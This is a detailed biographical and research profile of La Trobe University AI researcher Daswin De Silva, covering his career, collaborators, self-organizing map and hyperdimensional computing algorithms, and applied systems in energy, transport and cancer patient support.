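# Daswin De Silva, AI researcher at La Trobe University: career, research and public commentary

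## Education, posts and present position

Daswin De Silva is an artificial intelligence (AI) researcher and professor at La Trobe University in Melbourne, Australia. De Silva works in the university's business school and is deputy director of the Centre for Data Analytics and Cognition (CDAC), a research group that designs machine-learning algorithms and uses them to build working systems for outside organisations. De Silva also writes about AI for general readers.

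Damminda Alahakoon, who supervised De Silva's doctorate, directs CDAC. The centre is part of a business school, but in La Trobe University's *World class machine-learning helps solve industry problems*, Alahakoon says most of its staff are computer scientists and engineers, who do research across the university and abroad. A project may start with ten or twelve students, who explore its ideas through their PhDs. Partners have ranged from the energy company AGL to start-ups. The team also designed and teaches a Master of Business Analytics.

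Much of the centre's research concerns unsupervised learning, in which an algorithm finds structure in unlabelled data. A supervised algorithm learns from labelled examples, such as photographs that people have marked as showing a cat or a dog, while an unsupervised one gets only the photographs and groups them by similarity. CDAC calls its approach self-structuring AI, which La Trobe University defines as "learning structures that autonomously evolve" in response to unlabelled and disorderly data. The model's shape is not fixed before training starts. For example, a growing self-organizing map is a grid of nodes that adds nodes as it learns.

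Since 2023 De Silva has also published on large language models, neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. These models are the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT and are a type of generative AI. *I don't want AI in my online search*, from ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, describes generative AI as systems that learn from enormous amounts of data and can create new content from prompts.

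### Doctorate and early work at Monash

De Silva received a PhD in 2010 from the Faculty of Information Technology at Monash University, also in Melbourne. The thesis, *A cognitive approach to autonomous incremental learning* (De Silva, 2017, dated by its online release), addresses a common weakness of learning algorithms: training on new data can erase what they learned from older data. It proposes an algorithm that keeps a generalised record of each phase of learning and starts the next phase from it.

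Several academics share the surname, so the match needs some support. The Monash record has a longer name, Loku Pinnaduwage Daswin Pasantha De Silva, and no ORCID, the identifier that distinguishes researchers with similar names. But the supervisor and the subject point to the La Trobe professor. The thesis calls its algorithm Incremental Knowledge Acquiring Self-Learning. The *Daswin De Silva* page on dblp, a large computer science bibliography, lists a 2010 conference paper by De Silva and Alahakoon whose title uses nearly the same words, "Incremental knowledge acquisition and self learning from text". A second bibliography, under the heading *Daswin De Silva*, links ORCID 0000-0003-3878-5969 to a series of papers that starts in 2009 and includes the later La Trobe work. The identification is therefore close to certain, though it rests on matching records and not on a published CV. Neither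 the Monash record nor La Trobe's staff lists mention a first degree.

De Silva's earliest publication in dblp is a 2009 book chapter on unsupervised learning, written with Alahakoon and Shyamali Dharmage. Alahakoon also co-wrote De Silva's first journal article, a 2011 paper on mining electricity meter data for consumption patterns.

De Silva then turned to health information, publishing on it from 2012 to 2015 with Frada Burstein of Monash as a co-author on all but one of the papers. In December 2012 De Silva, Burstein and Julie Fisher had a paper at the Australasian Conference on Information Systems in Geelong, *Supporting personalised content management in smart health information portals*. Other papers dealt with patient-centred care for autism, heart measurements from a rural screening clinic, and data analysis for diabetes screening. In 2014 De Silva and Burstein published *An Intelligent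 Content Discovery Technique for Health Portal Content Management*, which addressed the upkeep of health portals, a task that depends on the knowledge and experience of a medical domain expert. Both gave their address as Monash's Centre for Organisational and Social Informatics.

### The move to La Trobe

That 2014 address is the last record of De Silva at Monash, and no public source dates the move to La Trobe. De Silva resumed publishing with Alahakoon in 2016 after a five-year gap, but co-authorship is poor evidence of where someone worked. *Beyond Social Media Analytics*, a La Trobe doctoral thesis from February 2020, is stronger evidence because its acknowledgements thank Alahakoon and, as co-supervisor, "Dr Daswin De Silva".

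By August 2023 De Silva was an associate professor and CDAC's deputy director. Times Higher Education's contributor profile, *Daswin De Silva*, also lists the deputy directorship. The profile accompanies a guide to using ChatGPT in research that De Silva wrote with Mona El-Ayoubi. By July 2025 De Silva was a full professor, with the byline "Professor of AI and Analytics" on an article about AI agents that ScienceAlert republished from The Conversation. La Trobe's own lists give the title as "Professor of Analytics and AI".

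De Silva has also held a visiting post in Sweden. Luleå University of Technology's *Daswin De Silva*, a staff page online in April 2024, lists him as a guest senior lecturer in the computer science division, in the research subject Dependable Communication and Computation Systems. The page gives no start or end date for the post. La Trobe University's *Department of Accounting, Data Analytics, Economics and Finance staff*, in turn, lists Evgeny Osipov, of Luleå, as an adjunct professor and Denis Kleyko, who has written with both Osipov and De Silva, as a visiting research fellow.

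### Main collaborators

Alahakoon is by far De Silva's most frequent co-author, with a name on 60 of the 86 journal and conference papers by De Silva that dblp lists, excluding editorials. Their shared interest dates from before De Silva's doctorate. In an earlier thesis, also for a Monash PhD, Alahakoon (2000) argued that neural networks suffer from having a structure that is fixed in advance and never changes, and presented models with an adaptable structure as the solution. De Silva's thesis ten years later belongs to the same research programme. The two have published together less often lately, at least in journals. Alahakoon is a co-author on only one of De Silva's eight journal items dated 2025 or 2026.

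Osipov brought vector symbolic architectures to the collaboration, a way of computing with very long vectors that stand for symbols and can be combined (also called hyperdimensional computing). Most of the eleven research papers that Osipov and De Silva have written together since 2019 use this method. The work continues, with a paper in *Neural Networks* in 2026. Luleå has also hosted CDAC students, and the acknowledgements in *Beyond Social Media Analytics* thank Osipov for a research visit there.

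There is less evidence of what the other regular collaborators contributed, because a bibliography shows co-authors and topics but not who did which part. Xinghuo Yu co-wrote twelve papers with De Silva between 2016 and 2021, nearly all on machines and sensors in physical settings: video surveillance, robots, driver behaviour and energy use in smart homes. Yu is probably also a co-author of the 2011 paper on electricity meters, where dblp lists the unlikely name "Daswin Yu".

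Milos Manic has co-written thirteen research papers with De Silva since 2022, on subjects including chatbots, energy systems and cybersecurity. Andrew Jennings co-wrote nine papers with De Silva from 2022 to 2024. Eight concern energy, and one presents an open dataset of electricity, gas and water use across a university's campuses. Nishan Mills is a co-author on all nine of the Jennings papers and on ten more. Mills's work with De Silva began in 2020 with a study of pedestrian and vehicle movement in cities, and has since covered a mental health chatbot, emotion analysis and AI agents that detect sleep apnoea.

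### Publication record

In February 2026, De Silva's dblp page listed 41 journal papers and four journal editorials or prefaces to special sections that De Silva helped to edit. It also listed one book chapter, four preprints and 45 conference papers, which carry more weight in computing than in most disciplines. Three of the preprints duplicate journal articles, so the total of 95 items counts some work twice.

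| Years | Journal papers | Editorials and prefaces | Conference papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2011 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2012–2015 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2016–2019 | 8 | 3 | 12 |
| 2020–2023 | 19 | 0 | 21 |
| 2024–February 2026 | 12 | 1 | 6 |

Nearly all of this output dates from 2016 or later. The busiest year was 2022, with six journal papers and eleven conference papers, nine of them at the Human System Interaction conference. The total is a slight undercount because the bibliography, which specialises in computer science, omits the 2014 article with Burstein, published in a medical informatics journal.

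De Silva is the first author of eleven of the 86 papers. In computing, the first author is usually the person who did most of the hands-on work, often a doctoral student, and supervisors tend to be listed later. The low figure is consistent with a centre that runs its projects through PhD students. It also means that teams built most of the systems associated with De Silva, and the author lists alone do not show how much of any one system was De Silva's own work.

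### The AI strategy post

De Silva's July 2025 byline in ScienceAlert lists a second title after the professorship, Director of AI Strategy, La Trobe University. A job advertisement from two months later suggests that the role is narrower than the university-wide office this title implies. In *AI Strategy and Industry Engagement Lead* (2025), La Trobe University sought a half-time academic, for twelve months, to "work closely with the Director of AI Strategy" on the AI strategy of "LBS", the La Trobe Business School. The strategy covered teaching, research and industry engagement. The academic would coordinate AI projects across functions, advise on emerging technologies and on what employers want from graduates, and help build AI literacy, the knowledge needed to use AI and judge its output.

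The advertisement does not name the director, but it lists De Silva, under the professorial title, as the contact for enquiries. Together with the byline, this makes it likely that De Silva directed strategy for the business school and not for the whole university. The advertisement is also the best available guide to what the job involved, since La Trobe has published no account of De Silva's work in the role.

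The university had a separate and larger plan, the Responsible AI Adoption Strategy. It launched the strategy alongside a three-year agreement with Microsoft and the security firm CyberCX, as Dudley-Nicholson reported in *Major Australian university launches 'AI first' policy* for the news agency AAP. Vice-chancellor Theo Farrell wanted students and staff to adopt AI in every area of study, and suggested that the problem behind cheating might be outdated forms of assessment. The university has more than 35,000 students, according to Microsoft's *La Trobe University's AI-first vision*. It also appointed Dr Zhang, an education technology researcher, as a vice-chancellor's fellow to support the strategy's implementation and development, according to La Trobe University's *AI expert appointed VC's Fellow*.

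In March 2026, La Trobe University announced in *La Trobe appoints Australia's first Pro Vice-Chancellor (AI)* (2026) that Phil Laufenberg, then head of AI at Macquarie University in Sydney, would become pro vice-chancellor for AI and chief AI officer from 6 April. Laufenberg reports directly to Farrell and leads the Responsible AI Adoption Strategy across all schools and professional divisions. The university aims to give every student and staff member access to advanced AI tools by 2027. iTnews reported in *Macquarie Uni's AI chief heads to La Trobe* that Laufenberg had overseen an in-house generative AI assistant for 3,500 staff at Macquarie.

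The announcement does not mention De Silva or imply that Laufenberg took over De Silva's job. A pro vice-chancellor who coordinates AI across a university can work alongside a professor who runs one school's strategy. It is less clear whether De Silva still runs that strategy. La Trobe University's *La Trobe Business School staff*, as it stood in February 2026, lists De Silva as Professor of Analytics and AI with no strategy title, as does the department's list from April 2026. The missing title is weak evidence that the post had ended, because the lists have room for only one title per person. Alahakoon's entry also omits the directorship of CDAC.

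The April list shows that the business school's programme had not ended. It names Zafar Issadeen as AI Strategy and Industry Engagement Lead, the position advertised the previous September. So the job of assisting a Director of AI Strategy was filled in the month Laufenberg started. Issadeen had already written two papers with De Silva in 2024, one of them on a university module in AI literacy. No public source from after that April identifies the director.

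## Learning algorithms that build their own structure

De Silva's work on algorithms starts from the growing self-organizing map (GSOM), which Alahakoon designed in the late 1990s and De Silva adapted to data that arrive over time. De Silva later worked with Osipov and others on vector symbolic architectures, which can also map unlabelled data but need far fewer training steps.

### The growing self-organizing map

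The GSOM is a variant of the self-organizing map (SOM), which the Finnish researcher Teuvo Kohonen introduced in the 1980s. Each node in a SOM holds a weight vector, a list of numbers with one entry for each attribute of the data. Training adjusts these weights until similar items land on the same node or on nearby ones. For example, a table might describe 150 flowers by four measurements each. A SOM turns this table, which has too many dimensions to plot directly, into a flat map on which flowers of the same species tend to cluster.

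The analyst has to choose the size and shape of a SOM before training. Alahakoon (2000), in *Data Mining with Structure Adapting Neural Networks*, objected that people use these maps precisely when they do not know how their data are structured, so they have no good basis for the choice. They may find out only after training that a different grid would have been better. The GSOM avoids this by starting small:

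1. Create four nodes in a square and give them random weights between 0 and 1, the range to which the data are also scaled.
2. Take a data item and find the node whose weights are closest to it in straight-line distance.
3. Move that node's weights towards the item, and move its neighbours' weights by a smaller amount.
4. Add the distance between the item and the node to a running error total for that node.
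5. When the total passes a growth threshold, add new nodes in every free position beside the node. A node in the interior has no free positions, so it spreads its error over its neighbours instead.
6. Repeat until new nodes become rare. Then run the data through again without growth, making smaller adjustments, to smooth the map.

A high error total means that a node represents too many items, or items too unlike it, so this part of the map needs more nodes. The starting weights of the new nodes continue the trend of the old ones. If two nodes in a row have weights of 0.4 and 0.5 for some attribute, the next one starts at 0.6. Random starting weights would disturb the order the map had already reached.

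The growth threshold, GT, comes from a short formula:

GT = −D × ln(SF)

D is the number of dimensions (attributes) in the data, ln is the natural logarithm, and SF is the spread factor, which the analyst sets between 0 and 1. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so the minus sign makes the threshold positive. The closer SF is to 1, the lower the threshold. The table gives the threshold for data with four attributes. Its last column is calculated as if every item lies 0.3 away from its closest node.

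| Spread factor | Growth threshold | Items a node receives before it triggers growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.21 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 2.77 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 3 |

In practice the distances shrink as the weights adjust, so the true counts would be higher. But a map with a spread factor of 0.8 still grows much sooner than one with 0.5, ends up with more nodes, and separates the data more finely.

The analyst therefore still has to choose the level of detail instead of the dimensions of the grid, but the level of detail is easier to revise. *Dynamic self-organizing maps with controlled growth for knowledge discovery* (Alahakoon, Halgamuge and Srinivasan, 2000) proposed starting with a low spread factor, which gives a small overview map even for a very large data set. The analyst can then remap only the interesting clusters with a higher factor. Because the formula already accounts for the number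 of attributes, the same spread factor is meant to give comparable maps for data sets with different numbers of attributes.

Amarasiri, Alahakoon and Smith (2005), in *HDGSOM*, reported that growth can suffer when the data have a very large number of dimensions, as text and DNA data do, and presented a modified version. A likely reason is that, under the formula, the threshold rises faster with the number of attributes than the greatest possible distance between an item and a node does. With 10,000 attributes and a spread factor of 0.5, the threshold is about 6,931 but the greatest distance is only 100, so a node would need at least 70 items to trigger growth, however badly it matched them. With four attributes and the same spread factor, it could need as few as two.

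The map appeals to analysts mainly because they can inspect it. Each weight refers to an attribute of the original data, so an analyst can see what the items in a cluster have in common. Alahakoon also developed a way to extract written rules from the clusters. Inspection is most useful when the data has a few named attributes, like the measurements of a flower. A node with a weight for each of 10,000 words is much harder to read.

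### Learning from data that arrives over time

A GSOM grows only during training. If more data arrive a month later, the analyst can retrain the map on everything, which takes longer each time, or train it on the new data alone and risk losing the old patterns. *Incremental knowledge acquisition and self learning from text* (De Silva and Alahakoon, 2010) addressed this problem with the algorithm from De Silva's doctoral thesis, which uses the GSOM to learn from each period's data and adds an aggregation layer to carry the results forward. With a stream of news reports, for instance, January's map would yield a condensed set of topics, and learning from February's reports would start from those. The paper applied the algorithm to patterns of meaning in text.

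*Extending dynamic SOMs to capture incremental changes in data* (Ganegedara, Vidana Pathiranage and colleagues, 2014) described the algorithm as able to take in new knowledge without disrupting the old, but also discussed several limitations. The paper changed how the algorithm uses the spread factor and how it generalises from one period to the next. De Silva was not an author, but Alahakoon, one of the algorithm's original designers, was one of the six, so the paper was not an independent test.

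From 2017 De Silva and CDAC's doctoral students applied the idea to other kinds of data. dblp lists three papers from that year on incremental or stream learning, for video surveillance, detecting events in short social media posts, and streams from connected devices. Another 2017 paper covered training a self-organizing map across many computers. Several versions for video followed in 2019 and 2020. Some used two streams of input and "transience", a form of deliberate forgetting, to recognise human activities. A 2021 paper dealt with concept drift in industrial systems. Concept drift occurs when patterns in the data change, so a model trained on last year's readings no longer fits this year's. The centre also used this family of algorithms in its traffic, energy and health projects.

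### Vector symbolic architectures

The vector symbolic architectures that Osipov brought to the collaboration represent each symbol, such as a word, a colour or a position, with a hypervector, which is a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries. The basic hypervectors are random, and with so many entries, any two of them are almost certain to be nearly unrelated, so a program is very unlikely to confuse one symbol with another.

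Two operations combine hypervectors. Binding joins two of them into a third that resembles neither, and often represents an assignment, such as "the colour is red". Bundling adds hypervectors entry by entry, and the sum resembles each of its parts. With ∘ for binding and + for bundling, a program could store a red ball as:

ball = colour ∘ red + shape ∘ round

To retrieve the colour, the program unbinds "colour" from "ball". The result is "red" plus some noise left over from the shape. The program then picks the stored symbol closest to this noisy vector. The description of the ball takes up no more space than a single symbol, but each further pair adds noise, so a hypervector of a given length can hold only a limited number of pairs.

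In one version of the method, each entry of a hypervector is an angle. Binding adds the angles and unbinding subtracts them. If one entry is 50° and the other is 330°, binding gives 380°, which is the same as 20°. Subtracting 330° then gives 50° again. Binding a set of hypervectors with the same partner turns them all by the same angles, which usefully preserves how similar they are to each other.

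The collaboration first used such vectors to improve existing self-organizing maps. dblp lists two 2019 papers by Kleyko, Osipov, De Silva and others. One encodes text statistics as hypervectors for a self-organizing map, and the other presents an integer version of the map for digital hardware.

### Hyperseed

In *Hyperseed*, Osipov, Kahawala and colleagues (2021) built an entire unsupervised learning algorithm out of vector symbolic operations, which they believed was the first. De Silva and Alahakoon were among the seven authors. A journal version came out in 2024.

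Hyperseed gives each node of a grid its own hypervector, made so that neighbouring nodes have similar ones. These never change. The algorithm learns only one further hypervector, the seed, which translates data items into positions on the grid. Each learning step is a single addition:

new seed = old seed + (data item ∘ target node)

Unbinding the item from the seed now gives the target node plus noise, so the item lands on that node. Because binding preserves similarity, similar items land nearby without a learning step of their own. The algorithm then finds the item in the data that matches the grid worst and assigns it to a node away from its current position. In one demonstration with seven European languages, the team made only four updates, one for each corner of the map. Swedish, French and Bulgarian, which the updates had not used, still formed sensible groups.

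Hyperseed is less flexible than the GSOM in one respect, because its grid has a fixed size that the user must choose in advance. But it is faster than an ordinary SOM, because it needs only a handful of additions, while the SOM adjusts its weights thousands of times.

The largest test was to identify which of 21 European languages a sentence was written in. The team trained on 22,791 passages of 1,000 characters each and tested on 21,000 sentences, 1,000 per language, averaging about 150 characters. They reduced every text to 26 plain letters and spaces, counted its trigrams (sequences of three characters), and compressed the counts for the 19,683 possible trigrams into hypervectors with 5,000 entries.

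With a single seed, accuracy fell as the number of languages rose, because every update added noise to the earlier ones. Using ten seeds with about three updates each, the team reached at best 91% accuracy on all 21 languages. The benchmark, a nearest-neighbour classifier that gives a text the label of the most similar known example, had scored 97% in earlier research using the full trigram counts. Hyperseed therefore made about three times as many mistakes as a simple supervised method, although it had learned from only 30 updates.

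Two smaller tests compared Hyperseed directly with an ordinary SOM. On six synthetic data sets, Hyperseed made one update from one randomly chosen item and averaged 94.8% accuracy against the SOM's 94.3%, effectively a tie. The other test used the Iris data set of 150 flowers from three species. Trained on only 30 of them, Hyperseed classified 93% of the other 120 correctly in its best run with three updates. The SOM's target was 95%, which it never reached with so little training data. With 120 training flowers, it reached the target after 200 passes, or 24,000 updates. Hyperseed used far fewer updates, but the comparison favours it because its 93% would also have missed the SOM's target.

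Osipov and colleagues describe this as few-shot learning, meaning learning from very few examples. The term fits the number of updates but can mislead about the amount of data used. In the language test, the algorithm searched the whole training set to choose the item for each update. The team also had to pass all the labelled training data through the finished map to label its nodes, because Hyperseed learns without labels and could not otherwise name a language. The Iris result is better evidence that the method can work with little data, though Iris is a small and easy problem.

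The team acknowledged other limits. A flat map cannot show every complicated shape in the data, and Hyperseed is no better than a SOM in this respect. In the language test, the team based the number of updates on the number of languages, which someone with truly unlabelled data would not know. Choosing target nodes at random gives adequate accuracy, but the resulting map shows little about how the groups relate. For a readable map, the user has to place the targets deliberately, for example in the corners.

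### Cheaper hardware and spiking networks

The team designed Hyperseed for neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons exchanging brief pulses, or spikes. The slowest part of the algorithm is the search for the node that best matches an item, because an ordinary processor has to compare the item with every node in turn. Osipov and colleagues ran this search on Intel's Loihi chip, in a task with five languages. Accuracy was 84%, the same as on an ordinary processor, and the search took the same time on a grid of 900 nodes as on one of 8,100.

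This was only a partial demonstration. The seed was trained on an ordinary processor, and the team had to shrink the hypervectors from 10,000 entries to 400 because the chip could not handle more than about 500. They measured accuracy and search time but not energy use, so the test does not show how much power the chip would save.

De Silva returned to this problem in 2025 with Sumanasena, Osipov, Dmitri Rachkovskij and Ross Gayler. *Implementing Holographic Reduced Representations for Spiking Neural Networks* (Sumanasena et al., 2025) deals with a version of vector symbolic architectures whose entries are ordinary numbers instead of angles. Binding is harder in this version because it uses circular convolution, in which every entry of the result combines all the entries of both inputs. With three entries each, the first entry of the result is a₁b₁ + a₂b₃ + a₃b₂, and the others follow the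 same pattern. Spiking neurons cannot hold a number directly, so a network has to express it through the pattern of its spikes. In the scheme the Hyperseed team had described for Loihi, an earlier spike stands for a larger value.

Sumanasena and colleagues start from the premise that neuromorphic computing is more energy-efficient and scalable than conventional computing, a more confident view than that of the field as a whole. Aimone (2025), in *Neuromorphic Computing*, noted that people increasingly see the technology as a low-power alternative, but that its computational value has been hard to define precisely. Other groups are working on the same combination. *Distributed Representations Enable* (2024) presents a vector symbolic method for programs that move between a set of states, and reports that it scaled to large programs on Loihi 2, the successor to the chip used in the Hyperseed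 test. In November 2026, *Fully Spiking Neural Implementation of Lambda-Calculus Beta-Reduction via Biologically Documented Mechanisms* (2026) applied spiking neurons to the lambda calculus, a minimal formal model of computation.

### Graphs without trained representations

The newest paper in this line, from 2026, applies hypervectors to graphs, which are sets of points joined by links, such as the atoms and bonds in a molecule or the people and friendships in a social network. The usual tool for graphs is a graph neural network, in which each point repeatedly collects information from its neighbours. Training the network to pick out the information that is useful for a particular task takes a lot of computation.

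Kahawala, De Silva, Osipov, Rachkovskij and Gayler developed a graph vector function architecture that constructs hypervectors for whole graphs and single points by fixed rules rather than training. Only the model that uses those vectors to solve the task needs training, so the same vectors can serve several tasks. Osipov (2026) reports in *VSAONLINE. SEASON 12. March 16, 20:00GMT. Sachin Kahawala*, the announcement of an online talk about the paper, that the method was more accurate than several classic graph neural networks on benchmark data sets and needed substantially less training time.

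This is a stronger claim than any made for Hyperseed, which at best matched an older unsupervised method, because here the hypervectors beat trained neural networks at the networks' own tasks. However, those networks were "classic" ones, and beating well-known early designs does not show that the method would beat the best current ones. The work has also moved some way from its starting point, since the classifier needs labels even though the vectors it uses do not, and nothing in the architecture grows as the GSOM does.

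### The shift to large language models

Large language models also learn from unlabelled data, but at a far larger scale, and they now handle much of the text analysis for which De Silva and Alahakoon built their 2010 algorithm. Osipov and colleagues warned in 2021 that it would be unreasonable to expect Hyperseed to match deep learning, the family of many-layered neural networks that includes language models, and they did not test the two against each other. The case for the smaller methods therefore depends on situations where a large model is impractical, such as a sensor with little power, a robot that must respond without a network connection, or an analyst who wants to see a table of measurements laid out as a map. The training-time results for graphs support part of that case, but the evidence on energy use is weaker because the Loihi test did not measure it.

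De Silva's publications have changed with the field. The last titles in dblp's list that mention growing self-organizing maps are from 2021. Since 2023, seven papers have had ChatGPT, language models, generative AI or retrieval-augmented generation in their titles. Four have continued the vector symbolic work, and three of those appeared in 2025 or 2026, including one on robot motion.

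## Applied systems and industry partners

De Silva and colleagues have built systems for energy, transport and health care. Some use the incremental algorithms that CDAC developed for data arriving over time. The health systems have the most published evidence behind them. One, which monitors online cancer support groups for signs of distress, was used in live sessions at a Canadian service.

### Energy

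The energy work began with the 2011 framework for finding consumption patterns in electricity meter data. A meter that takes a reading every half hour produces 17,520 readings a year, so 100,000 such meters produce about 1.75 billion. The readings are hard to interpret because they have no labels to show which came from an air conditioner and which from an empty house, but unsupervised learning can still group customers with similar habits.

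UNICON, the 2022 open dataset of a university's electricity, gas and water use, gives other researchers a common set of readings from several campuses on which to test their methods. dblp lists two related papers by the group from the same year, one on forecasting energy use and the other on measurement and verification. Measurement and verification means estimating how much energy a building would have used without an upgrade, in order to work out how much the upgrade saved.

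In 2023 the group began adding ChatGPT to chatbots for energy systems. A 2024 conference paper by Gihan Gamage, Mills, De Silva and others presents a chatbot to support decisions on reaching net-zero emissions. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from documents fetched for the question. A typical system works like this:

1. Split the documents into short passages and turn each into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings.
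2. Turn the user's question into an embedding too, and find the passages closest to it.
3. Give the language model those passages together with the question, and tell it to answer from them.

This helps with facts that weren't in the model's training data, such as last month's gas use on one campus, and lets the user check the answer against the passages. The answer can still be wrong if the search returns the wrong passage or the model misinterprets the right one. The 2024 design is also "multi-agent", meaning that several AI agents share the work. In such a design, one agent might look up meter readings while another searches policy documents and a third writes the answer.

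These bibliography entries show that the work was published, but not that an energy company used it. *An artificial intelligence life cycle* (De Silva and Alahakoon, 2022), an article on how to run AI projects, offers a firmer sign of commercial work. Its worked examples include a "micro-profiling service for a large energy retailer", which it follows from conception to production. Such a service sorts customers into small groups by how they use energy. The main text does not name the retailer or report what the service achieved.

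### Transport

The main transport system is a road traffic management platform that Dinithi Nallaperuma, De Silva, Alahakoon and six others published in 2019. It uses online incremental learning, which suits traffic because roadworks or a new housing estate can quickly make an old model wrong.

Two other papers extend the work. One, also from 2019, combines incremental learning with vector symbolic methods to group vehicles' routes through a city. The other, a 2020 paper by eight of the platform's nine authors and two new colleagues, uses data from connected devices to profile commuters' behaviour. De Silva and Alahakoon list the traffic platform among the highlights of CDAC's work but do not name a road authority that adopted it.

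### Text mining of patient forums

Online support groups hold many first-hand accounts of illness, but keyword search works poorly on them. A search for "I'm a 40 year old woman taking Nexium for heartburn" can return posts where 40 is not an age and no one has heartburn. *Text Mining for Personalized Knowledge Extraction From Online Support Groups* (Bandaragoda, De Silva and colleagues, 2018) presents a system that first works out who wrote each post and what it is about. Two of the five authors worked at Austin Hospital in Melbourne. The paper lists De Silva at La Trobe, so the move from Monash came no later than 2018.

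The team collected about 800,000 posts by 72,066 people on the patient.info forums. For each post, the system determines whether the writer is describing an experience or giving advice, estimates the writer's age and gender, and picks out symptoms and medicines.

Age is difficult to identify because a number may also be a dose or a length of time. The program extracts each one- or two-digit number with five words on either side, and a classifier trained on 2,212 labelled snippets scores how likely it is to be an age. The program keeps snippets that score above 0.7, then adds 0.25 for the present tense and another 0.25 if the subject is "I". If someone writes "I am 52 years old", which scores 0.8, and elsewhere "I was 11 years old when it started", which scores 0.75, the additions raise the scores to 1.3 and 1.0, so the program chooses 52.

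The program infers gender from cruder clues. For example, it takes "my husband" as a sign that the writer is a woman, which is wrong for a man married to a man. The team also had to correct the medical software it used, which had mistaken the word "today" for a drug of that name.

The search finds experiences that mention the same symptom and medicine, then ranks them by how closely each writer resembles the person searching:

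relevance = A × exp(−d² / σ) + G × m

Here d is the difference in age, and m is 1 if the genders match and 0 if they do not. A and G are the weights for age and gender, and σ controls how quickly relevance falls as d grows. With both weights at 1 and σ at 50, a post by a woman of 45 scores 1.61 for the woman of 40, and a post by a man of 40 scores 1.00.

To check the extraction, experts labelled 500 posts as experience or advice, and 300 writers by age and gender. Precision, the share of the program's labels that are right, was above 0.9 for both kinds of post. For age and gender, average precision and recall, the share of true cases that the program finds, were above 0.85, counting an age as right if it was within two years. The program could work out age and gender for only 47% of posts. It also missed men more often than women, so women probably wrote less than the 83% it reported of posts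 with a known gender.

The team tested the search much less thoroughly, comparing its top results for the heartburn query with those of two keyword searches. They reported no trial with patients. Bandaragoda and colleagues ran the method on a collected copy of the posts, not as a service on the site, though they call it "successfully trialled on an active online support group".

The same extraction became the first part of a larger system called PRIME (Patient Reported Information Multidimensional Exploration). In *Machine learning to support social media empowered patients in cancer care* (2018), De Silva, Ranasinghe and colleagues ran PRIME on 609,960 conversations among 22,233 patients in ten prostate cancer forums to learn how patients chose a treatment and how they felt over the following year. They kept the 6,457 patients who had disclosed both their treatment and how they had chosen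 it.

PRIME sorts these patients by sentence patterns, counting "I decided on surgery" as a personal choice and "my urologist recommended surgery" as following advice. It placed 3,883 people in the first group, 420 in the second, and 2,154 who relied on both in a mixed group. To measure emotion, the team started with a list of feeling words and used word and phrase embeddings to find similar terms. The results needed checking because "joyful" was one of the closest neighbours of "sorrowful".

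The doctor's experience was the most influential factor in all three groups. Patients who followed advice expressed more negative emotion than the others, and the mixed group stayed active in the forums all year. These results depend on sorting patients correctly into the three groups, and De Silva and colleagues give no error rate for that step. For example, someone who writes "I decided on surgery" may well have followed a doctor's advice without mentioning it.

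### The AI co-facilitator

PRIME's successor worked during live conversations rather than analysing old ones. The partner was Cancer Chat Canada, a service of the de Souza Institute in Toronto. One or two therapists lead each text chat among six to ten people. The therapists cannot see faces and can miss a sign of distress when several people type at once.

*Natural Language Processing–Based Virtual Cofacilitator for Online Cancer Support Groups* (Leung, Wouterloot et al., 2021) sets out the plan for an AI co-facilitator that would monitor the chat and alert the therapist. The team included De Silva, Alahakoon and CDAC's Achini Adikari. In 2022, Adikari, De Silva and several of the Canadian researchers published a follow-up paper on "empathic conversational agents" for this kind of work.

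The training data were about 80,000 messages that 430 participants had written over two years. Software masked names and other identifying details, and people then checked for any it had missed. De Silva and colleagues had expected PRIME to work just as well for other illnesses, but here it needed more than its eight basic emotions. Therapists asked for hopelessness, loneliness and distress as well, and people had to label new examples.

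In the plan, the co-facilitator updates its estimate of each person's risk of distress every 30 minutes during a 90-minute session, and of their level of participation every five minutes. It also measures group cohesion, the sense of belonging that members express in messages such as "I am glad to be part of this group". After the session, it summarises each person's concerns and suggests resources. To make these suggestions, it groups similar participants using an unsupervised incremental algorithm, an approach De Silva had worked on since doctoral study.

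*Artificial Intelligence–Based Co-Facilitator (AICF) for Detecting and Monitoring Group Cohesion Outcomes* (Leung, Wouterloot and colleagues, 2024) describes the cohesion detector. Three classifiers vote on each message, and hand-written rules then adjust the score, for example by halving it for the past tense or setting it to zero for a negation. The team ran the detector on 34,048 messages, and human scorers checked a fifth of them. Precision was 0.99 but recall was only 0.52, so the detector was almost always right when it flagged a message but missed nearly half of those it should have flagged.

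After retraining, recall rose to 0.70 and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, reached 0.82. The scorers checked only 296 messages in that second round. The detector still missed three in ten cohesive messages, often because they lacked obvious words such as "we" or used idioms like "been there".

Leung, Ng and colleagues (2023) reported the most informative test, a trial in live groups between 2019 and 2021, in *Therapist Feedback and Implications on Adoption of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Co-Facilitator*. Adikari was a co-author, but De Silva was not. The trial recruited 11 therapists and 156 participants. The co-facilitator first ran out of the therapists' sight in three groups, and then in beta tests with ten. Its F1 score was 0.71 for distress and 0.88 for recommended resources.

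The team also asked participants to pick an emoji for their mood every half hour, and compared the answers with the distress the system had detected. The correlation was 0.29 in the first half hour and 0.21 in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the last half hour it was too weak to distinguish from chance. Detected distress showed no relationship with scores on a standard questionnaire about cancer-related distress. People do not always type what they feel, so a system that analyses only text may never closely match their own reports.

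Therapists in a small focus group still found the system useful. One saw a warning that someone was in distress and directed that person's group to give them more support. Another worried that if a patient came to harm, a warning could be used as evidence that the therapist had been negligent. The therapists generally preferred the emoji check-in, which used no AI and had been added by the researchers only to test the system.

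Leung and colleagues concluded that the dashboard might need more work, and planned to study video and wearable sensors next. The trial is good evidence that an outside partner used the system with real patients, but not that the service kept using it afterward.

### Chatbots and agents for patients

CDAC released at least one health system to the public, Bunji, which De Silva and Alahakoon describe as "an empathic chatbot for mental health support". It was in Google's app store by August 2021, but the listing does not show how many people installed it or whether it helped them.

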